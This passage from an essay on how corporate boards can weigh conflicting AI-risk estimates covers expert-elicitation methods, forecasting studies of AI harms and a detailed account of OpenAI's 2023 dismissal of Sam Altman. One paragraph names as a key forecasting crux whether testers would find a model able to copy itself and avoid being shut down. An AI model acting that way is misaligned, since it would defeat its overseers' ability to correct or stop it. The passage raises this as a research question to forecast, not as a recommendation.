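The researcher's ranges are four times narrower, but eight of the 20 answers fell outside them when only two should have. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of 100 or more, while information scores seldom do, so overconfidence reduces an expert's weight far more than vagueness does. The model usually also gives no weight to experts whose calibration scores are below a cut-off.

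If the virologist then estimates a 30 percent chance that the safeguards have a serious flaw and the researcher estimates 5 percent, the weighted average is 29.5 percent, compared with 17.5 percent if they count equally. Directors can understand why the two averages differ without understanding virology.

The test seems necessary, because Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 applications.

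However, that comparison is biased in the model's favor. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier tests of the same kind because they judged the weights by the model's own scoring formula, on the same seed questions used to set them. A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the result. According to Resources' *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, researchers have done this for 62 studies, and performance weighting still helped. But this shows only that good answers to some seed questions predict good answers to others. Researchers can seldom check whether they also predict good answers to the real questions, because those are rarely resolved in time.

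Calleo found another problem, which could easily arise at an AI company. The weighting model assumes that the seed questions are independent. If all 20 questions concern the same older AI model, and it was unusually easy to attack, an expert who didn't expect that can be penalized for many mistakes instead of one. In his simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 percent of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example carry only as much information as 12 independent ones, the simplest correction raises the researcher's calibration score from 0.006 to 0.058 and the researcher's weight from 2 to about 16 percent. A director who sees performance weights should ask how varied the seed questions were.

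### Delphi, IDEA and the seismic procedure

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes the core of the method as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity makes it harder for the most senior person to sway the others, and a second round lets people correct answers to questions they misread. The second round can also pull people toward the middle when they have learned only that they are outnumbered.

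In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts estimate alone, discuss the results, and then estimate alone again. The organisers average the second estimates. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that the discussion is for clearing up ambiguous wording and sharing evidence, and that the experts don't have to reach a consensus.

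In the 1980s, two large American studies gave very different estimates of the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear plants. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, led by Robert Budnitz, responded in 1997 with a procedure that separates two jobs experts usually combine. Proponents argue for their own models in front of the other experts. Evaluators set aside their preferences and weigh every model, then produce a distribution meant to cover the full range of technically defensible views. A separate panel reviews the work throughout.

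| Method | Do the experts talk to each other? | What the board would receive | What happens to a lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's model | Not necessarily | An average weighted by test scores | Dominates if her scores are much better |
| Delphi | Only through anonymous summaries | The group's answers after the last round | May give in to the majority |
| IDEA | Yes, between two private estimates | An average of the second estimates | Keeps her estimate, as one of many |
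| Seismic procedure | Yes, at length | A weighted range of defensible views | Stays in the range if her view is defensible |

The seismic procedure fits a board's problem best, because directors need to know whether estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are both reasonable. But its fullest version takes years and relies on experts mostly agreeing about what makes a model defensible, which AI safety experts don't yet do. A board could still copy the division of labour by asking someone with no stake in the launch which estimates a competent person could hold, and why.

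The first attempts to use these methods for AI risk had modest results. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between. The experts differed greatly in how uncertain they said they were, and they disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they hope the numbers will help experts find where they disagree. A board might use such estimates for the same purpose.

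### Twenty-two people who disagreed about AI

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what they really disagree about and what evidence could settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group were all specialists.

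At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Eight weeks later, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. The debate may not have caused the drop from 25 to 20 percent, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

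Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the possibility that people hadn't tried hard enough or had misunderstood one another. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

They then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute reasonably points out in its summary of the project that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

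The groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the concerned group a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The median year in which participants expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

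Much of the remaining disagreement came from broader differences in how the two groups reasoned. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

This is discouraging for a board that hopes another long meeting will produce agreement. The sample was small, and the institute had chosen people because they disagreed, but a larger project had the same result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side materially changed the other's views. Scientists in other fields seem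 somewhat more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of those surveyed said a collaboration had changed someone's beliefs, 24 percent said it had not, and most of the others said it was complicated.

However, a board may not need the two sides to agree on a number. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another believed that a 1 percent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance. If a safety lead and a chief executive both estimate a risk above the company's limit, the directors can decide without knowing whose estimate is right.

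### Whose forecasts have done better

Most of the questions that these 22 people worked on will be answered in 2030. The best evidence for now comes from an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions from that tournament that have been answered so far. On AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and the specialists 8.6 percent.

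Other records of AI forecasts show the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The chief executive of an AI company may therefore be a good source on how capable the next model will be.

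These results count against the sceptics' assumption that change is usually slow, at least for AI capabilities, but they are much weaker evidence about danger. Across all subjects in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. A board therefore can't use short-term scores to decide whose estimate of a catastrophe to believe. More reassuringly, the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

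### Estimates of specific harms

In newer studies, experts have estimated the risk of specific harms, which is closer to what a board has to decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from July 2025, is the closest to the invented case. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems, and fell back to 0.4 percent if strong safeguards were also in place.

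*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The study defined a catastrophe using thresholds such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. For dangerous AI capabilities, the figure was 21.5 percent, or 12 percent with practical precautions.

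The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the likelihood of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the probability by 2050 at 62 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 70 percent. The two groups nearly agreed, although they had been far apart on extinction. Both placed about a quarter of that probability before 2031, which implies very roughly a 16 percent chance by then.

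That is less than the 21.5 percent that the Delphi experts gave to one kind of risk, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. Differences between the studies could explain this. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the institute reports medians. The Delphi definition also included harms that are hard to count, such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A director who sees "experts say 20 percent" in a board paper should ask which experts, what counted as harm, and whether the figure is a mean or a median.

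Boards can also get estimates from AI models at little cost. By July 2026 several models were about as accurate as superforecasters on a standard test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a median estimate of 6 percent from four leading models and 2 percent from human experts for the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. The models' estimates ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. They are a useful second opinion, but the models' good record is on questions whose outcomes are now known, and a company's own model is an awkward choice for judging that company's risks.

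### Organised dissent

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what was later called the science court. Scientists on each side of a public controversy would present their evidence and cross-examine one another before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would publish its view of the facts and leave the policy to elected officials. An American government task force recommended an experiment in 1976, and Minnesota's governor proposed a court for a dispute over a power line, but the court never met, so there is no good evidence on whether the idea would work. The usual objection is that facts and values are hard to separate, since a verdict such as "safe enough" involves both.

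Researchers have tested two simpler methods, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate attacks the group's plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group debates the two. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared these methods with ordinary consensus-seeking among business students. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus-seeking, but members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to keep working together. Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments favoured devil's advocacy over relying on a single expert's advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent.

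Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist, doubted that playing a role could replace real disagreement. In an experiment she published with Brown and Rogers in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than groups with a devil's advocate, even when the advocate was known to believe the argument. One explanation is that people feel less need to reconsider when they know someone has been told to object. The experiment did not test whether groups reached the right answer about a risk, so it is only indirect evidence for a board.

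A board with a worried safety lead should probably hear from her rather than from a colleague whom the chief executive has asked to "put the other side". A devil's advocate is more useful when nobody objects. On a risky launch, that may mean the people with doubts have kept quiet.

### A briefing a board could run

These methods can be combined into a briefing that takes a few days. Nobody has tested the whole format on a real board, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others.

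| Step | What each person does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreed facts | Both advisers sign a list of facts they accept and attach the transcripts and the full list of tests | Fairly good, but indirect: lay judges did best when opponents agreed or when they could check quotations |
| 2. Two written cases | Each adviser writes a short case with a probability and a range, before seeing the other's | Good in laboratories for hearing both sides; good in forecasting for collecting estimates separately |
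| 3. What would change their minds | Each names an observation and gives the estimate they would hold after it | Weak for producing agreement; useful for choosing the next test |
| 4. Mutual questioning | Each questions the other, and then the directors ask about whatever is missing | Mixed: it helps when listeners can follow the reasons or check the facts |
| 5. Outside assessor | Someone the board has chosen says which claims the evidence supports and which estimates are defensible | Indirect: experts lean toward whoever hired them, so the board should do the hiring |

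For the third step, the directors in the invented case could ask both advisers what they would think after an outside team had spent two weeks attacking the safeguards.

| | Safety lead | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team breaks the safeguards | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of a serious attack within a year, as they see it now | 1% | 0.01% |
| The same risk if the team succeeds | 1.8% | 0.055% |
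| The same risk if the team fails | 0.2% | 0.005% |

If the board's limit is a risk of 0.5 percent, the test is worth running even though the two advisers' estimates will still differ by a factor of more than 30 whatever the team finds. A failed attack would bring the safety lead's estimate below the limit, and both advisers would then support release. Directors should therefore look for observations that could move an adviser's estimate across the company's limit, even if the advisers would still disagree about the size of the risk.

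A director can also check whether each adviser's answers are consistent. The adviser's present estimate should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely the adviser thinks each result is. For the safety lead, that is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 percent. If the chief executive said instead that a successful attack would raise his estimate to 1 percent, and still thought success 10 percent likely, his present estimate would have to be at least 0.1 percent. That is ten times the figure he gave the board, and he should explain the difference.

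The directors, not the assessor, should decide on release. They should also write the assessor's instructions and send both advisers' cases together, so that neither adviser explains the dispute first. Finding a qualified assessor with no ties to either side could easily take longer than the week before a launch, so a board that wants this step should sign a contract with one before it has a dispute.

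## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had to decide, without an adversarial briefing or an outside assessor, whether they could rely on their chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of them voted to dismiss him. Four days later the company agreed to take him back, and three of the four lost their seats. The episode is a rare chance to see how a board uses indirect evidence about an executive, and how much it can learn from that evidence about the danger of AI models.

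Much of the public record comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose. Most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath. The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late under the three-year statute of limitations, and that the judge agreed. Neither the jury nor the judge decided who had told the truth or whether Altman had been candid with his board.

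The witnesses had their own interests. Two of the most important, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, had left OpenAI to found AI companies. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). His criticism of its chief executive therefore went against that financial interest, which makes it somewhat more credible.

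### What two executives brought to the directors

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and its board had six members. Three of them worked there: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were independent directors. Sutskever and the independent directors voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever was the best placed of the four to judge whether a model was dangerous, but the case he brought to the others was about Altman's conduct.

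Sutskever had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he said he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for other reasons. He then took his concerns to Toner. After more discussions, one or more of the independent directors asked him for screenshots, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

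Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, the chief technology officer. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she had already complained to Altman directly. In a September 2022 document, Murati told him that constant changes in priorities were causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her rather than to other people.

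The directors therefore had two senior executives making similar complaints, but on many points they had only one source. The memo included a claim that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also passed on Murati's claim that Brockman's previous employer had essentially fired him. When a lawyer asked why he had not checked this with Brockman, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me."

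Sutskever "fully believed" what Murati told him, so he would probably have repeated her claims whether or not they were true. By the test for counting experts, his agreement added little evidence on these points. His account was stronger evidence about things he had seen himself. For example, he testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

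Some of the people who supported the dismissal also had a personal stake in it. The directors made Murati interim chief executive, although she does not seem to have wanted the job on the terms they offered. Toner had published a paper in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. If Toner knew this, she had a personal reason to want Altman gone first. These interests were a good reason to check the complaints, though they do not show that the complaints were false.

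### The dismissal and the staff letter

On 16 November the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment. According to Altman's account in Lopatto and Field (2026), *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, they told him he had not been consistently candid with them and refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the dismissal in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. The public announcement gave no examples either.

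Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as its strongest supporter. Practical obstacles soon ended the talks.

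Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and everyone else at the company. More than 750 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept. Good Morning America reported that this was nearly all of the company's 800 staff, and that they called for the board to resign and for Altman to return.

The 750 signatures were not strong evidence that Altman was honest, because Murati and Sutskever, whose complaints had led to the dismissal, also signed the letter asking the board to reverse it. Murati signed first. Sutskever had not changed his mind about the memo. In The Journal's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk*, he calls his signature a "Hail Mary" to stop the company from being destroyed.

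Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, also signed the letter for a reason that had little to do with Altman's honesty. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees also had a financial reason to want the company to survive. A sale of some of their shares was pending, and the company's collapse could have made those shares nearly worthless. Nobody has established how many people signed for that reason. The letter did show that the directors could not run the company without its staff, whatever the board's legal powers.

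The directors had counted on Murati to help persuade the staff. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way opinion would go and didn't realize that her own support would legitimize the decision. A board that acts on an executive's private complaints should therefore find out beforehand whether that executive will repeat them to colleagues.

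Altman returned on the condition that the old board leave and be replaced by one that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice's (2026) report of his cross-examination. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo stayed.

### What the witnesses said about Altman's candor

Toner testified that no single incident had caused Altman's dismissal. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, quote her describing a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she also mentioned manipulation of board processes and complaints from two members of his management team.

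Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, which she learned of from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Finding out this way did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the whole board had been extremely concerned about the launch. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony should get somewhat less weight, but on this point it matches Toner's.

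A second example comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. According to the summary, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

McCauley said in her deposition that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described repeated crises caused by Altman's behaviour and a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

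Murati's account is more mixed. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive, but also that she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. During the crisis she had texted Altman that the directors had gone through "all the reasons and the issues with you" with her. They may have explained their reasons without convincing her. Either way, Murati did not think that an executive who deceived people necessarily had to be removed.

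Altman denied the accusations, saying he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", and attributed the dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. In California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, he says he was "not trying to deceive the board" and regrets the misunderstandings.

The complaints differ in how well the directors could know that they were true.

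| Complaint | How the directors knew | Did it depend on Murati? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman launched ChatGPT without telling the board | They experienced it themselves | No |
| He said a committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved one | Toner found out later | Apparently not |
| He misreported legal advice about a safety review | Screenshots in the memo | Yes |
| He set executives against one another | Murati and Sutskever told them | Partly |
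| Y Combinator pushed him out for similar behaviour | The memo, third-hand | Yes |

The first two are the strongest evidence about his candor towards the board, and the directors had them before they read the memo. Leaving the directors to find out about ChatGPT for themselves would be a failure of candor even if Altman never lied about it. His account of miscommunication could fairly easily explain one such incident, but it becomes less convincing if several people independently report similar ones. Much of the memo did not come from independent reports, which makes it harder for an outsider to judge.

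### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a safety review?

OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board, separate from its board of directors, that reviewed models before release. In 2023 Altman and Murati disagreed about whether a new model had to go through it. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the review was unnecessary. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she said (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

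Sutskever included this in his memo as a section about Altman "lying to Mira" about Kwon's opinion. He had seen Murati's screenshots and believed her, but he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he later realised that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed it either.

Some later accounts are less accurate than Murati's, or at least inconsistent with it. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested to an expert witness that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, although Murati testified that she had made sure it was reviewed. In Business Insider's account of McCauley's testimony, the dispute is about a launch in India. That sounds like a separate incident, described in *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, in which Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before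 the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

A director with no technical knowledge could have sorted out most of this.

| Question | Who or what could answer it | Best available answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did Altman tell Murati? | The messages between them | That the lawyers said no review was necessary |
| What had Kwon told Altman? | Kwon | Something different, according to Murati |
| Did the rules require a review? | The written rules, and Kwon | Disputed |
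| Did the review take place? | The Deployment Safety Board's records | Yes, according to Murati |
| Did Altman know his statement was false? | Altman, and his messages with Kwon | Murati thinks he lied; Altman denies deceiving people |
| Was the model dangerous? | Test results and technical experts | No witness testified that it was |

The first four questions are about process and have definite answers that someone at the company knew. The fifth is harder because people can say false things by mistake. Kwon might have said that one kind of release needed no review, and Altman might have thought this covered another kind. The directors could have interviewed Kwon to learn whether such a misunderstanding was plausible, then asked Altman what his statement was based on.

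Sutskever knew of no discussion among the directors about interviewing Kwon or the others named in his memo, although he had written in it that they might want to talk to some of them. The directors may have made enquiries without telling him, but WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, also found that they had acted without a full inquiry. Sutskever later testified that second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation".

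Murati had handled the original problem better than the directors handled her account of it. She took one claim to the person who could confirm or deny it. When the answers conflicted, she chose the cautious option, which required one extra review but no proof that Altman had lied. A board can often do the same. If an executive says a test is unnecessary and the responsible lawyer disagrees, the directors can order the test first and investigate the executive afterwards.

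### What WilmerHale found

After Altman's return, a special committee of the new board hired WilmerHale to review what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. The committee never published the firm's report, but in March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to the dismissal. Worries about "product safety or security", the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners had not caused the decision. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

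The finding about product safety is compatible with the complaints about safety reviews if the directors' objection was that Altman had misinformed them or their colleagues about a review, not that the model was unsafe. Murati made a similar distinction when she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", even though one of her examples was a safety review.

The summary leaves open the main factual question, whether Altman had been candid. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons for it, meaning that they sincerely believed Altman had not been candid. Bret Taylor, the new board's chair, likewise says in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) that the old board had acted in good faith.

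There are reasons to want the full report. A board that had taken office as part of Altman's return commissioned the review, chose what to publish and declared its full confidence in him on the same day. Zilis testified that she was most worried that the public had not learned what really happened. But Sutskever, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on the independence of Taylor and Larry Summers, the directors who oversaw the review. The published criticism of the old board's process is also credible because Sutskever, who was a member of that board, agreed with much of it.

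### The reasons for secrecy and speed

Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. The memo also had a section about "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback. If the directors believed that section, they had reason to think that anyone they interviewed might face retaliation, and that each interview made Altman more likely to find out about the discussions.

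This is a serious argument because a chief executive controls much of what a board sees and the careers of most people who could contradict him. If he hears of an investigation early, he can prepare witnesses or try to replace the directors. Altman had already discussed Toner's possible departure from the board. New appointments could also have restored the majority friendly to Altman that had deterred Sutskever for a year.

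Sutskever, however, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience, rather than using this argument to defend the pace. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The employees' letter also objected to the process. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* criticised the directors for a surprise attack that gave Altman no chance to justify himself.

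The critics are right that the case for secrecy became much weaker once Altman knew. On 17 November the directors could have suspended him, announced an independent investigation, and started interviewing Kwon, Lightcap and the others that afternoon. Altman could still have phoned his allies, and the staff might have revolted anyway, but the directors could have told employees to expect the reasons within weeks. Instead they asked several hundred people to accept a serious accusation without evidence or any prospect of seeing it later.

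Hearing Altman's account would also have been useful even if the directors expected him to lie. People are hardly better than chance at spotting lies, so the directors could not have relied on how honest he seemed. But his answers would have given them specific claims to check against Kwon's memory and the written record. If he had said that Kwon approved the exemption on a certain day, for example, Kwon could have confirmed or denied it.

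The directors had some good evidence and may well have been right about Altman, but their process left them unable to show that they were, and they lost the support of people who shared their concerns. WilmerHale found that the directors had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way".

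### From candor to risk

People might infer from Altman's alleged lack of candor that a board cannot oversee safety if it cannot trust its chief executive, or that a chief executive's lack of candor shows that the company's models are more dangerous than he says. Accounts of the case often blur these two inferences by describing it as a fight over AI safety.

Suppose, as before, that 2 percent of models like the one under review are seriously dangerous. Suppose also that a candid chief executive reassures the board about 95 percent of safe models but only 10 percent of dangerous ones, while a less candid one reassures it about 95 percent of each.

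| Who reassures the board | Chance of danger before | Chance of danger after |
|---|---|---|
| The candid chief executive | 2% | 0.2% |
| The less candid one | 2% | 2% |

The less candid executive's reassurance is worthless, so it leaves the directors' estimate of the danger unchanged. Under the stricter of the earlier cut-offs, a 1 percent chance of danger, they could release the model on the candid executive's word, but with the less candid executive they would first need the missing evidence from somebody else.

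The record supports this first inference fairly well. The directors had learned of ChatGPT from outside the company's leadership, and they were reportedly told that a committee had approved three enhancements when it had approved only one. If they could not trust Altman to say whether a review had happened, they had even less reason to trust his account of its findings. McCauley also testified that the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", which is a reason to fix the problem before a more dangerous model arrives. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors concluded more broadly from the memos that Altman could not be trusted with a role on which humanity's future depended.

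David Schizer, a professor at Columbia Law School, defended a version of this inference at the trial. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side had paid him at least $300,000, and Murati's testimony contradicts the assumption about the missing review. But his reasoning does not depend on that assumption, because a false statement about whether a review is required is a problem for a board even if someone else ensures the review happens. When OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, Schizer replied that he did not need to in order to say what a board's responsibilities are.

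A board that distrusts its chief executive can still oversee safety, though more slowly and with more effort, unless he is its only source of information. Murati continued to manage the release of models under an executive she considered deceptive by checking what he told her. A board can do some of this checking if test results reach it directly and staff can speak to it without the chief executive's permission.

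The second inference depends on lack of candor being evidence of danger, which it is only if it is more common when models are dangerous than when they are safe. If Altman was equally likely to mislead the directors in both cases, learning that he had misled them should leave their estimate at 2 percent. If he was one and a half times as likely to do so when a model was dangerous, their estimate should rise to about 3 percent.

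Sutskever's memo, if accurate, points towards the first of these possibilities. He described a consistent pattern of behaviour in both personnel disputes and safety reviews. It had supposedly begun at Y Combinator, where Altman had no dangerous AI models to hide. More habitual behaviour would give the directors a stronger reason not to rely on Altman, but would make any one instance weaker evidence about a particular model.

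A better argument for the second inference is that an executive who misstates the rules for safety reviews may cause staff to skip some, and an unreviewed model is more likely to contain an unnoticed danger. By Murati's account, no review was skipped for GPT-4 Turbo. Campbell said the version of GPT-4 in India did miss a review, but she did not think that model posed a huge risk. She wanted the company to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

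Six months after the dismissal, Jan Leike, a former senior safety researcher at OpenAI, made a related complaint. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024) that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is more direct evidence about safety than anything in the known parts of the memo, because it concerns how the company treated safety work. But it is evidence about priorities, and a company can have poor priorities without yet having built anything very dangerous.

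No witness testified that any particular 2023 model was more dangerous than OpenAI had admitted. This is weak evidence that the models were safe, because the directors were investigating Altman, not the models. Even a completed review would have left some doubt. Toner described building AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, and said the Deployment Safety Board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash".

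The record therefore supports the claim about oversight much better than the claim about danger. A director who concludes that a model is dangerous should stop its release, but one who concludes only that the chief executive is unreliable should get the evidence from other sources before deciding. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, suggests a way to do this when he argues that Altman should not decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack.

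Under a new chief executive, the independent directors would still have depended on others to tell them what the tests showed, and any successor to Altman would also have had launches to defend. OpenAI later set up a board committee to oversee safety decisions. Such a committee could in principle have helped the old board even if every accusation against Altman was false.

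## Disputes between engineers and managers in spaceflight

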